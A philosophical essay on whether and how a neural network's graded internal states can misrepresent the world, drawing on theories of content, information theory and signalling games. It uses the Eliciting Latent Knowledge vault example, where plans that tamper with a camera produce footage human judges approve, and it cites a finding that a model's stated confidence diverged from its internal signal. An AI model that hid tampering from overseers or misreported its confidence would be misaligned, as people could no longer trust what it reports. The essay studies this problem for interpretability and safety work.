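# When a network's degrees of confidence misrepresent the world

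## What a graded internal state is and what it would be for one to be wrong

A predictor is a trained neural network whose task is to assign probabilities to things it has not observed, such as the next word of a text, tomorrow's rain, or the next minute of footage from a security camera. A weather model that gives rain a probability of 0.3 neither accepts nor rejects the claim that it will rain. If it does rain, it is not obvious that the model made a mistake, or that the states inside the network that produced the 0.3 were wrong. Philosophers have written a great deal about how a state of a brain or a machine can represent the world falsely, but their standard examples are states that represent something either as true or as false. How a state that comes in degrees could misrepresent the world is less settled. The question matters to anyone who wants to find out what a trained network has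 learned about its surroundings and where it is wrong.

### From activations to a probability

Large language models are the most familiar predictors, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how one of them turns text into probabilities. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. An embedding layer maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space of many dimensions. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, and each block recomputes them in the light of the surrounding text. These intermediate vectors are the network's hidden activations. After the last block, a linear layer produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number, the logit, can be positive or negative, and it is higher for tokens more likely to come next. Finally the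 softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The exponential makes every term positive and preserves the order of the logits, and dividing by the sum of the terms makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible outputs and that the logit for "no" is higher by 2.2. At a temperature of 1, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favor of "no", so "yes" has a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 2, the odds are 3 to 1 and "yes" has a probability of 0.25. At 0.5, the odds are 81 to 1 and the probability is about 0.01. Changing the temperature affects only the last step of the network's computation. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the non-arbitrary choice. But the output is only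 the end of a long computation, and the quantity of interest may be found earlier in it.

That quantity is a graded state, an internal state that comes in degrees and serves as a probability in the network's computation. It can differ from the output in more than its numerical value. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows the pattern but not the current position needs a probability for each of the three positions, and has to revise all three with every new symbol. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities the belief state. Before any symbol arrives, each position has probability 1/3, and the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is 1/2. After a 0 and then a 1, the observer can be certain that the random bit comes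 next, but the chance of a 0 is still 1/2, so the prediction is the same as when the position was completely unknown.

Shai and colleagues found such distinctions in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that they had trained on sources of this kind. One source emitted two random bits followed by a third bit that depended on both. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The belief states could be recovered from the activations of all layers together but not from the last layer alone, because by that layer the network had discarded differences it didn't need for predicting the next symbol.

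Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same structure in six open language models that had never trained on the sources used in the tests. They fed each model strings of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. They fitted probes, which are small models that estimate a quantity from another network's activations. At the best layer, the probes recovered the belief state with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues also altered the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Substituting an unrelated belief state made the model's predictions much worse, while better-targeted changes left them about as accurate as before.

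The alterations matter more than the high scores because a probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several sciences use the notion of representation, argues that information in one area that affects no other area may not count as a representation. The belief states in these language models do have such effects. However, they come from artificial sources with a known right answer, and nobody has such an answer for most of what a model computes about the world. Evidence from more ordinary tasks supports the same conclusion. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) traces a model's decisions to decline a question to internal signals of confidence, which its stated confidence and its output probabilities each convey only partly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that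 a model that forecasts events stated overconfident probabilities but had a well-calibrated internal signal, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things happen.

### Credence, content and misrepresentation

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.75 that it will rain tomorrow is fairly confident of rain, and on the usual view this confidence is a real mental state that helps to explain why the person packs an umbrella. Calling a network's graded states credences requires an argument, because softmax probabilities attach to tokens, which are bits of text, whereas credences attach to propositions, which are what sentences express. Keeling and Street conclude that language models may plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They note that probes can distinguish true sentences from false ones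 better than chance, but that a probe would also succeed if the network had something like desires whose strength happened to track the truth. "Graded state" is the more cautious term because it leaves open whether the state is a credence.

The content of a state is what it represents as being so, and the state misrepresents the world when the world is not that way. Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* uses a familiar example, which illustrates the yes/no case. A fly passes a frog, the frog's brain goes into a certain state, and the tongue shoots out. Suppose the content of the brain state is "that's a fly". One day a small metal pellet goes past, the same state occurs, and the frog swallows the pellet. The state had the same content as before, but it was false because the passing object was not a fly.

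Many things carry information but cannot be false in this way. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. He called this natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* stresses that thoughts are different, since a thought that Colleen has measles keeps its meaning even if she is well. A theory of content therefore has to explain how a physical state gets a meaning that it keeps even when it misrepresents the world.

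### The disjunction problem

On the simplest theory, the causal one, a state means whatever regularly causes it. Suppose some state occurs in a person when she sees horses, and one evening a cow in poor light causes it too. We would ordinarily call the state false, because it means "horse" and the animal is a cow. But on the causal theory, the cow is one of the causes that settle the state's meaning. The state must then mean "horse or cow", which makes it true of the cow. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian makes the general point that the theory counts everything that can cause a symbol among the things the symbol correctly applies to, which leaves no room for error.

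Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave the classic statement of this difficulty, now called the disjunction problem. Fodor traced the problem to the way these theories build meaning out of correlation. Correlations can be stronger or weaker, but "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation". The state in the example even correlates better with "horse or cow" than with "horse", so a theorist who looks for the best correlation will choose the content that removes the error. The same problem arises for contents without an "or". Roche and Sober note that one could equally ask why the frog's state means "fly" and not "dark object". In each case the state would never be wrong if it had the broader content, and the theorist must give a reason for rejecting that content.

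It does not help much to say that cows do not *reliably* cause the state. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, explains that a full enough description of the evening, including the light and the distance, will give conditions in which cows cause the state every time. Some mistakes are also perfectly regular, as when a person always takes shrews for mice.

Fred Dretske proposed that the correlations set up during a learning period fix a state's meaning, so that later departures from them count as errors. Fodor objected mainly that no sharp line separates learning from use, and that a cow in poor light would have set off the state during the learning period too, had one appeared. If the answer is that a teacher would have corrected the learner, then the theory relies on the teacher's intentions, which are the kind of meaningful state it was meant to explain.

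Fodor thought an appeal to purpose was more promising. A faulty thermometer misrepresents the temperature because it is *for* measuring temperature. The width of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both air and body temperature, but the coin is not for measuring either, and there seems to be no fact about which of them it gets wrong. Fodor later proposed that a state caused by both horses and cows means "horse" because cows would not cause it unless horses did, while horses would still cause it even if cows did not. None of these proposals is generally accepted, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that accounts of representation in machine learning face the problem as much as any others.

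Two features of network training suit Dretske's account. Training can end on a definite date, which answers Fodor's complaint that no clear line marks the end of learning, and an explicit numerical penalty replaces the teacher. But the penalty compares the network's predictions with data that its trainers supply, such as the next word or the next frame of video. Training on video, for example, corrects mistakes about the footage but gives no direct correction about facts that no camera recorded. It therefore does not by itself settle what an internal state means when the state seems to concern such a fact.

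### The vault

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem in AI safety of getting a predictor to reveal facts that it has worked out but people cannot see. In their Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an automated vault that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show under each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to human judges. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage would look good as well. A predictor that forecasts such footage accurately must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The aim is to train a reporter, a system that answers questions about what the predictor's internal states represent, so that it reveals the tampering. In their main test case, the predictor computes a joint probability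 distribution over many hidden facts. The reporter then has to convey degrees of confidence, and judging whether the predictor is mistaken about the diamond requires an account of what it is for a degree of confidence to be wrong.

In a small example of this difficulty, a predictor monitors the diamond in the vault for 1,000 nights. On 100 of them the camera flickers, which puts the predictor into an internal state, *r*. Thieves swap the diamond for a fake on 10 of those 100 nights and no others. Whenever the predictor is in state *r*, it gives "swapped" a probability of 0.1.

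| | Swapped | Not swapped | Total nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker, state *r* | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No flicker | 0 | 900 | 900 |

On each of the ten nights when the diamond on the pedestal is a fake, the predictor gives 0.1 to the claim that someone swapped it. One could call the predictor wrong, since it puts 0.9 of its confidence on something false and, if forced to answer yes or no, would presumably answer no. But it may only lack information. Nothing in state *r* distinguishes these nights from the ninety on which the camera flickered and the diamond stayed where it was, and a theft occurs on exactly one in ten of the nights with a flicker. One could also say that the predictor has some information about the theft. The rate of theft across all 1,000 nights is 1 in 100, so the flicker raises the probability tenfold, and an owner told the figure of 0.1 might well go and check.

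Which verdict is right depends on the standard of error, and there are three main candidates. By the standard of truth, a state is wrong to the extent that its probability is far from 1 when the claim is true, or far from 0 when it is false. The gap on this night is 0.9, and statisticians use penalties called scoring rules to turn such gaps into a measure of error. By the standard of frequency, known as calibration, the predictor makes no error in state *r*, because one in ten of the claims to which it gives 0.1 turn out true. By the standard of chance or evidence, the state is wrong to the extent that its probability differs from how likely the theft really was that night, or from how probable the predictor's evidence made it. The counts in the table do not determine either figure. For example, if a thief had planned for weeks to strike on that date, the theft may have been almost certain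 before the camera flickered.

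## Why a state defined by the information it carries cannot be wrong

All three standards compare a probability of 0.1 with something outside the predictor, so they assume that state *r* represents 0.1. The predictor's output does not settle whether it does, since internal states and outputs can differ. If a state's content is nothing more than the information it carries, the content will always fit the world, and no state will ever be mistaken. This is a problem for defining the content of *r* as the information it carries about the diamond, which is otherwise a natural approach because information is objective, comes in degrees, and has a well-developed mathematics.

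### Dretske's condition

Dretske's theory of knowledge rests on a strict definition of information, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates and defends. A signal *r* carries the information that *p* if and only if *p* is certain given the signal and was not certain without it:

$$P(p \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(p \mid k) < 1$$

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. The connection also has to be lawful. If two strangers' phones always happened to ring at the same time, neither phone's ringing would carry information about the other's caller.

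By this definition, state *r* carries no information about whether anyone swapped the diamond, because given *r*, the probability of a swap is 0.1 and the probability of no swap is 0.9. It does carry the information that the camera flickered. On the other 900 nights the predictor is in a different state, *q* (for quiet). If the pattern in the table is lawful, *q* carries the information that the diamond was not swapped, because it raises the probability of no swap from 0.99 to 1.

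Dretske has three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made "the diamond was swapped" and "the guard took a bribe" each 0.91 probable would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, their joint probability is only 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that both happened. Second, if C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may still make A less than 0.9 probable. Information could then be lost along a chain even though every link passed it on, which would violate what Dretske calls the xerox principle. Third, no threshold below 1 seems to match what we mean by knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

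Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that real instruments never meet the condition. Geiger counters miss some particles and register others that are not there, and physicists have reported measurements with standard errors for more than a century. Suppes willingly accepted the consequences that Dretske wanted to avoid, namely that a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises ought to be more doubtful than any one of them, and that information decays as people copy it. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls the difficulty the Stringency Problem and also finds it in alarm calls, frowns and animal tracks. Dretske allowed us to ignore remote possibilities, such as a demon who presses the doorbell, but children who ring and run away are not a remote possibility, so a ringing doorbell doesn't guarantee a visitor.

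The same objection applies to trained networks. A definition on which *r* carries no information about theft leaves out what made *r* interesting, which is that a theft is ten times as likely when *r* occurs.

Dretske's condition also excludes false information, because if *r* makes *p* certain, *p* is true whenever *r* occurs. Dretske accepts this and compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. His appeal to a learning period allows for false beliefs, but only because it gives a brain structure a role in addition to the information the structure carries at any given time.

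Lowering the threshold would allow error more directly. Birch considers this step in *Propositional content in signalling systems* but rejects it because it would mean giving up Dretske's principles about conjunction and copying, which seem too important to abandon. It would also have an odd result in the vault. With a threshold of 0.9, *r* would mean "not swapped" and would be false on ten nights. But the flicker lowers the probability of "not swapped" from 0.99 to 0.9, so the state's content would be a claim that the state itself is evidence against.

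### Skyrms's vector

Brian Skyrms, in the book *Signals* (2010), dropped the requirement of certainty. Skyrms holds that the informational content of a signal consists of the changes it makes to the probabilities of all the states the world could be in. The probabilities are objective, and Skyrms identifies them with frequencies. For a signal *r* and possible states of the world $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the content is a list of numbers, or vector:

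$$I(r) = \left\langle \log_2 \frac{P(s_1 \mid r)}{P(s_1)}, \; \dots, \; \log_2 \frac{P(s_n \mid r)}{P(s_n)} \right\rangle$$

An entry is positive if the signal makes that state of the world more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Each doubling of a probability adds one bit. For "swapped" and "not swapped", in that order, the vector of state *r* is

$$I(r) = \left\langle \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.01}, \; \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.99} \right\rangle = \langle 3.32, \, -0.14 \rangle$$

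This captures what Dretske's condition missed. The flicker makes a theft much more likely and an undisturbed diamond slightly less likely.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, use a simpler vector, which lists the probability of each state of the world given the signal. For *r* this is ⟨0.1, 0.9⟩. They add that a signal has no informational content if it leaves every probability unchanged. Each format leaves something out. An entry of 3.32 bits records a tenfold increase, which could equally be from 0.1 to 1, while ⟨0.1, 0.9⟩ does not show whether the flicker changed any probability. Scarantino therefore counts both the final probabilities and the changes in them as part of a signal's content. The choice between these versions does not affect the question of error, because frequencies determine the content in all of them.

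Skyrms also derives ordinary yes/no contents from the vector. A signal rules out a possibility if it reduces that possibility's probability to zero, and the signal's propositional content is that one of the remaining possibilities is true. State *q* rules out a swap, so its content is "not swapped". State *r* rules out neither possibility, so it has no real propositional content.

Birch proves that content defined by the information a signal carries can never be false. It would be false only if the signal ruled out some state of the world and also occurred at least once in that state. But if probabilities are frequencies, a signal rules out a state only if it never occurs in that state, so it cannot do both.

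If a thief swaps the diamond on a 1,001st night and the camera doesn't flicker, we would like to say that state *q* was wrong that night. But the probability of a swap given *q* is now 1 in 901, so *q* no longer rules out a swap and no longer means "not swapped", which is the content that would have made it wrong. *q* also loses that content for the 900 earlier nights, because the content belongs to *q* as a type of state and not to its separate occurrences. Skyrms uses the word "misinformation" for a signal that makes something untrue more probable, which is different from having a false content.

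### Calibration by definition

One might hope that graded contents avoid this problem because they don't rule anything out. In fact the same argument applies to them. Let $C_r(w)$ be the probability that state *r* assigns to a claim *w* as part of its content. According to the informational theory,

$$C_r(w) = P(w \mid r)$$

The state *r* is calibrated if *w* is true on a fraction $C_r(w)$ of the occasions when *r* occurs. If probabilities are frequencies, that fraction is $P(w \mid r)$, which is also how $C_r(w)$ is defined. Calibration therefore requires only that $P(w \mid r) = P(w \mid r)$, which holds for any state of any predictor, however poorly trained.

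Suppose a weather model prints "0.9" on a certain kind of day, but it rains on only one in ten such days. According to the informational theory, the internal state behind the forecasts means that the probability of rain is 0.1, which matches the weather perfectly, even though anyone would call the forecasts themselves overconfident. Likewise, if thieves become bolder and strike on 40 of every 100 nights with a flicker, state *r* comes to mean 0.4 and is calibrated again.

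This is a graded version of the disjunction problem. Each unexpected theft raises the number a little, so the content changes to fit what should have counted as an error, as it did with the cow and the "horse" state.

On a night with a theft, 0.1 is still far from the truth and may be far from the chance, because *r* does little to distinguish one flicker from another. But 0.1 is the right number for *r* because it is the only number that matches how often thefts happen when *r* occurs.

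A more sophisticated use of probabilities seems unlikely to help. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober 2019) examines 8 basic theories that rely purely on probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some solve the disjunction problem. Others solve the distality problem, which is to explain why a state is about a distant object and not about something nearer in the causal chain, such as the light that reaches the eye. None of them solves both. The vault example raises the distality problem too. State *r* coincides with a flicker on 100 nights out of 100 and with a theft on only 10, so a theory based on the closest correlation implies that *r* is about the camera and is never wrong.

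### Measuring knowledge in bits

We could stop asking what each state means and ask only how much a system's states, taken together, have to do with the world. On this approach, an artifact knows about something to the extent that the two share mutual information. This quantity is the average reduction in uncertainty about one of them that comes from learning the state of the other. Scarantino points out that it is also the average of Skyrms's entries, with each entry weighted by how often that combination of signal and world occurs:

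$$I(S;R) = \sum_{s,r} P(s, r)\, \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)}$$

Three combinations occur in the vault. A theft with a flicker has a frequency of 0.01 and an entry of 3.32. A flicker without a theft has a frequency of 0.09 and an entry of −0.14. A quiet night has a frequency of 0.9 and an entry of 0.0145. The mutual information is therefore

$$0.01 \times 3.32 \; - \; 0.09 \times 0.14 \; + \; 0.9 \times 0.0145 \; \approx \; 0.034 \text{ bits}$$

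This is a small amount, but thefts are so rare that the total uncertainty about them is only 0.081 bits. The predictor's states remove about two-fifths of that uncertainty.

Mutual information is too broad a definition of knowledge. Suppose a computer scans a room with a camera, finds a lost object and records where it is. The light that reaches the camera also leaves microscopic traces on the computer's metal case. In principle these traces depend on where the object is, so the case has mutual information with the object's location too. A coarser measurement would exclude the case, because it would miss the faint traces but still detect the record in memory. Choosing a measurement for that reason, however, already distinguishes information that something can use from information that nothing can use. Mutual information also gives an odd result for a machine that maps its own circuits. Everything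 has complete mutual information with itself, so by this measure the machine learns nothing about itself as the map grows.

The more serious problem is that mutual information doesn't measure error. Suppose an engineer crosses two wires, so that the predictor enters state *q* when the camera flickers and state *r* when it doesn't, while everything downstream works as before. The predictor now gives "swapped" a probability of 0 on every night with a theft and 0.1 on every quiet night. The mutual information is still 0.034 bits, because it depends only on how the states correlate with the world, not on the probability attached to each state. Someone who knew about the crossed wires could still learn as much from the predictor's state, even though the predictor is now wrong about every theft.

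No single night has a value of 0.034 either, and the figure is the same whether or not a thief came. Whether a message is wrong depends on its content, and, as Dretske points out, content cannot be averaged. If one message is that someone's grandmother has had a stroke and another is that a daughter is getting married, we can average the amount of information in the two messages, but not their content.

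### Three ways to make room for false content

A state's content can be wrong only if something other than the information the state currently carries determines that content. Birch proposes using the information a signal *would* carry in more favorable circumstances. The proposal draws on signalling games, a model of communication that the philosopher David Lewis introduced. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an action, and both get a payoff that depends on the action and the state of the world. Evolution or learning can bring the two to an equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing strategy alone. In a separating equilibrium, each signal corresponds to exactly one state of the world. For Birch, a signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the actual situation.

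Birch describes a game in which a sender, who may be needy or healthy, can ask for water at some loss to itself. In some versions, needy senders always ask and healthy ones sometimes do. A request then rules out neither condition, so on Skyrms's theory it has no propositional content. In the nearest separating equilibrium, only needy senders would ask. Birch concludes that the request means "I am needy" and, as we would naturally say, is false when a healthy sender makes it.

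The main difficulty is the word "nearest", because the nearest alternative may still be far from how the signals are actually used. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, imagine three equally likely states of the world and three signals. The sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2. In state 3 the sender almost always uses signal 3 and occasionally signal 2. The smallest change that would separate the states is to reassign signal 2 to state 2. So Birch's theory implies that signal 2 already means state 2, although the sender has used it only in state 3.

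Skyrms and Barrett instead take a signal's content from the situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. Female fireflies of one genus imitate the mating flash of another and eat the males that respond. The flash means "receptive female" because that is the information it carries between real mates, and it is false when a predator produces it. This is a good account of deception, but there is no deception in the vault. Predictor and owner have the same interests on all 1,000 nights, so there is no separate set of honest nights from which to take the content. Skyrms and Barrett do allow for occasional mistakes, since usage need only be close to an equilibrium, but ninety out of a hundred flickers occur without a theft, which is too many to count as occasional.

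Another proposal, the greatest surprise reduction theory, does not rely on hypothetical situations. It defines a signal's content as the event whose surprise the signal reduces most, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the event's probability. Given *r*, a swap is 3.32 bits less surprising than it is across all nights, and an untouched diamond is 0.14 bits more surprising. The content of *r* is therefore "swapped", even though a swap is still unlikely when *r* occurs. A signal can thus be false more often than true, as an alarm call might be if missing a predator were very dangerous.

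This result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Bayes's theorem implies that

$$\frac{P(e \mid r)}{P(e)} = \frac{P(r \mid e)}{P(r)}$$

State *r* occurs on a tenth of all nights, so neither ratio can exceed 10. Every event that happens only on nights with a flicker reaches that maximum. This includes both a swap and a harmless flicker, in which the picture flickers but nobody touches the diamond. If the possibilities are a swap, a harmless flicker and a quiet night, the first two tie for the greatest reduction in surprise. The theory combines tied events with "or", so *r* now means "a swap or a harmless flicker", which is true on all 100 nights.

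Birch calls the general difficulty the partition problem and admits that it also affects the theory of separating equilibria. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. They are mistaken if "leopard" and "cheetah" are separate possibilities, but not if there is only one possibility, "large cat". Defenders of the surprise theory can reply that every theory needs a list of possibilities, and that drawing it up is a separate task. But in the vault the list determines whether *r* is ever wrong, so drawing it up is part of explaining error.

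Payoffs would break the tie, because an owner who checks the vault gains something after a swap and only wastes time after a harmless flicker. Shea and colleagues use payoffs to define a signal's functional content, which measures how much each state of the world contributes to keeping the signal in use. They take as a baseline the average payoff each party would get if the receiver ignored the signals and always took the single best action. Functional content is a vector with one entry for each state. If both parties do better than the baseline in a state, its entry is the gain multiplied by the probability of that state given the signal. Otherwise the entry is zero. The entries are then rescaled to add up to 1.

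Suppose that a check costs 1 unit, that catching a swap is worth 20, and that predictor and owner share the payoffs. Without signals, the owner should never check, because a nightly check would cost 1 and bring in only 0.2 on average, so the baseline is 0. With signals, checking is worthwhile whenever *r* occurs, because the average return is then 2. They gain 19 if there has been a swap and lose 1 if there hasn't. Only swaps keep the practice going, so the functional content of *r* is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "swapped".

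Shea and colleagues use functional content to explain deception. In one of their examples, high-quality males always send a costly signal, low-quality males sometimes send it, and females accept half of the males who send it. The signal doesn't rule out either kind of male, but its functional content is "high quality", so it is false when a low-quality male sends it.

The definition has limits, several of which Shea and colleagues point out. A signal has no functional content unless the system is at an equilibrium maintained by selection. It also has none at certain equilibria where signalling is so burdensome that both parties would do better without it. And sometimes the content is too broad to allow error. If a snake call also gives some protection against wild dogs, dogs make up a small part of its content, and it is hard to say that a call in response to a dog is false.

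All three proposals imply that *r* means "swapped". (For Birch's theory, the nearest separating arrangement is the one in which the camera flickers only when there is a theft, since just 90 nights would have to change.) So *r* is true on the ten nights of the thefts and false on the other ninety. Though this may be a sensible description of an alarm, it is a poor description of a state that serves as a probability of 0.1 in the predictor's computation, since nothing went wrong on those ninety nights. These theories make error possible by replacing the probability with a plain statement. The vector of functional content does contain numbers, but these are shares in an explanation of why the signal persists, and Shea and colleagues stress that they are not probabilities.

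### Content from use

We need a theory that allows a state to have a probability as its content and that probability to be wrong. Shea (2014) develops one in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors* from research on monkey brains. In an experiment that Beck and colleagues modeled, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots, perhaps 51 percent, move in the same direction, and the rest move at random. The monkey gets a reward if it moves its eyes in the shared direction, which monkeys do almost as well as the evidence allows.

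Beck and colleagues explain this success with a three-stage computation. Neurons in area MT each respond most to one direction of motion, and together their firing represents a probability for every possible direction at that moment. Neurons in area LIP add up this activity over time, so their firing represents the probability of each direction given everything the monkey has seen so far. Addition is the correct way to combine the evidence under certain assumptions about the noise in the firing. Finally, the brain picks the most probable direction and moves the eyes that way.

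Shea agrees with Skyrms that a single signal can represent a whole set of probabilities, but denies that it does so just by carrying information. The firing in LIP carries information about many things besides the direction of the dots, including the light on the retina, the activity in MT, the eye movement to come and, to some extent, the number of dots. We single out the probabilities of the directions because later stages of processing rely on them, and because this reliance explains how the monkey earns its rewards. Learning set the system up this way because doing so brought rewards. Treating the firing in MT as a very inaccurate representation of the rewarded direction itself would not explain why the monkey does so well.

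On this view the probabilities that a state represents need not match the real ones. In the monkeys, Shea attributes any mismatch to noise. We can construct a larger mismatch by changing the vault example. Suppose that during training there was a theft on 40 of every 100 nights with a flicker. An inspection costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100 if there has been a theft. The controller, the part of the system that decides what to do, learned to order an inspection whenever *r* occurred. This saved 10 per night on average, and the controller would have ordered one at any price up to 40. It also learned to combine *r* with other evidence. If a guard reports a noise that is twice as likely with a thief as without one, the odds of a theft go from 2:3 to 4:3, and the controller treats the probability as 0.57.

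After training, a loose cable begins to make the camera flicker, and thefts now occur on 10 of every 100 nights with a flicker. State *r* now carries the probability 0.1, but the controller still uses it as 0.4. Each inspection costs 30 and prevents an average loss of 10. If the use that training established fixes the content of *r*, then *r* wrongly represents the probability of a theft as 0.4. It is equally wrong on nights with and without a theft, and this error can explain the wasted inspections. The informational theory implies that *r* now means 0.1, which makes it hard to see why the controller keeps overspending.

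The example goes further than Shea because the error is systematic. It requires that past rather than present success fix the content. If the controller kept learning from its losses, it would gradually come to treat *r* as 0.1, and Fodor's complaint that no sharp line separates learning from use would apply again.

Shea discusses another worry, that several contents might explain the same behavior equally well. In the experiment with the dots, every direction earned the same reward when it was correct, so the firing in LIP might represent expected reward, which is probability multiplied by the size of the reward. Other experiments have found that rewards strongly affect these neurons. The same doubt applies to the controller in the vault. It will pay up to 40 for an inspection if it puts the probability of a theft at 0.4 and the cost at 100, but also if it puts them at 0.1 and 400. In the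 second case *r* would be accurate, and the mistake would be in how the controller values the diamond.

The guard's report can distinguish these two descriptions. It raises a probability of 0.4 to 0.57, so a controller of the first kind would then pay up to 57. It raises a probability of 0.1 to only 0.18, but with a cost of 400 a controller of the second kind would pay up to 73. Only the second would therefore accept an offer to inspect the vault for 65. Shea knows of no good argument that rival interpretations will always be available, and thinks experiments should settle the question. How precisely use fixes a probability thus depends on how much the rest of the system does with it. If a controller only ordered an inspection whenever *r* occurred, any probability above 0.3 would explain its behavior equally well.

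## Whether the probability belongs to what is represented or to how strongly it is held

The way a controller acts can show that it uses state *r* as a probability of 0.1 or 0.4, but not whether that number is part of what *r* represents or how strongly that content is held. Being 0.7 confident that it is cold outside means holding a simple thought about the weather with a certain strength, whereas believing that there is a 0.7 probability that it is cold means having a more complicated thought, which contains the number. Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, applies this distinction to states of the visual system, and we can also apply it to states of a network.

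On the content reading, *r* represents the probability of a swap as 0.1, which is either true or false. On the attitude reading, *r* represents the diamond as swapped, and 0.1 is how strongly it does so. (Philosophers call belief and desire attitudes because they are different ways of relating to the same thing, which one can believe or want.) A strength can be closer to the truth or farther from it, but it is neither true nor false.

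On one of the ten nights when thieves swap the diamond, whether *r* is true on the content reading depends on which probability it is about. If it is about the frequency of swaps on nights with a flicker, *r* is true even though the diamond on the pedestal is fake. On the attitude reading, what *r* represents is true that night, but the strength is 0.9 below the maximum. The table compares the readings for a value of 0.1 and for 0.4, the value a controller kept using after the theft rate had fallen to 10 in 100.

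| Value of *r* | What happened | Content reading | Attitude reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Swap | True | 0.9 from the truth |
| 0.1 | No swap | True | 0.1 from the truth |
| 0.4 | Swap | False | 0.6 from the truth |
| 0.4 | No swap | False | 0.4 from the truth |

The readings conflict most sharply on a night with a swap. On the content reading, 0.1 is right and 0.4 is wrong, but on the attitude reading 0.4 is the better value that night because it is closer to the truth. Over all hundred flickers, 0.1 is closer on average, with a mean distance from the truth of 0.18, compared with 0.42 for 0.4.

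The attitude reading also helps with a difficulty from the previous section. Several theories implied that *r* means "swapped" and is therefore false on ninety nights, even though nothing seemed to have gone wrong. If the predictor represents a swap with a strength of only 0.1, the content is still false on those nights, but the error is small.

### Sensitivity without representation

Both readings assume that the state involves a probability. The best-known evidence for this in brains comes from an experiment by van Bergen and colleagues (2015), which Gross describes. People looked at striped patches and reported the angle of the stripes while a scanner recorded activity in the early visual areas V1 to V3. For each trial, the researchers calculated how strongly the activity supported each possible angle. People's reports varied less when the resulting distribution was narrow, and when it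 was wide they showed more of a common bias, judging nearly vertical or nearly horizontal lines to be more slanted than they are.

The link with variability held even among trials with the same angle, so the greater difficulty of judging some angles does not explain it. The researchers also calculated a separate distribution for each trial. Pooling the trials could have produced a spread even if the brain had represented only a single angle each time. In a later experiment on macaques, Walker and colleagues found that a model using the full shape of the distribution did better than one using only a single best angle.

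In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, Block (2018) doubts that such findings show that perception is probabilistic. As Gross explains, Block's main objection is that a system can be sensitive to something without representing it. For example, the roots of pea plants respond to how variable the nutrients are in different patches of soil, not just to local changes in the amount, but it would be controversial to say that the plants represent this variability. The experiment on peas measured only growth, while the experiments on vision examined a state between stimulus and response. But Gross grants that if we imagined such a state in the plant, it would still be controversial to say that it represented anything.

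Gross replies first that the states in visual cortex plausibly meet Shea's requirement, because the information they carry about probabilities helps explain the system's success. They would then represent probabilities as part of their content. Gross's second reply is that the probabilities may belong to the attitude instead. Suppose a state already represents the stripes as vertical. How strongly it does so depends on its role in later processing, and Gross argues that this leaves no further question about whether the brain represents that strength or is merely sensitive to it. On this view, perception could be probabilistic without representing probabilities.

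In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, Shea objects that only some of a state's effects can determine its attitude. A signal's timing, for example, may influence later processing without mattering to the computation. If a flicker merely slowed the controller down, the delay would correlate with the probability of a theft but would not be a degree of confidence in one. Block's question therefore applies to the attitude reading too, since we still need to know which of a state's effects determine its attitude.

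### What might favor one reading

Gross considers several reasons for preferring one reading to the other, and both philosophers find them inconclusive. Young children and some animals can apparently be more or less confident without having the concept of probability, which suggests that having a strength of confidence requires less than representing a probability. But this may not apply to vision, since evolution could have supplied the ability to represent probabilities. The attitude reading also doesn't require objective probabilities for the state to represent correctly. A defender of the content reading could reply that a state can represent probabilities even if there are none, as some philosophers say about colors. But it would then be hard to explain how the state acquired this content, since it could not have carried information about probabilities that don't exist.

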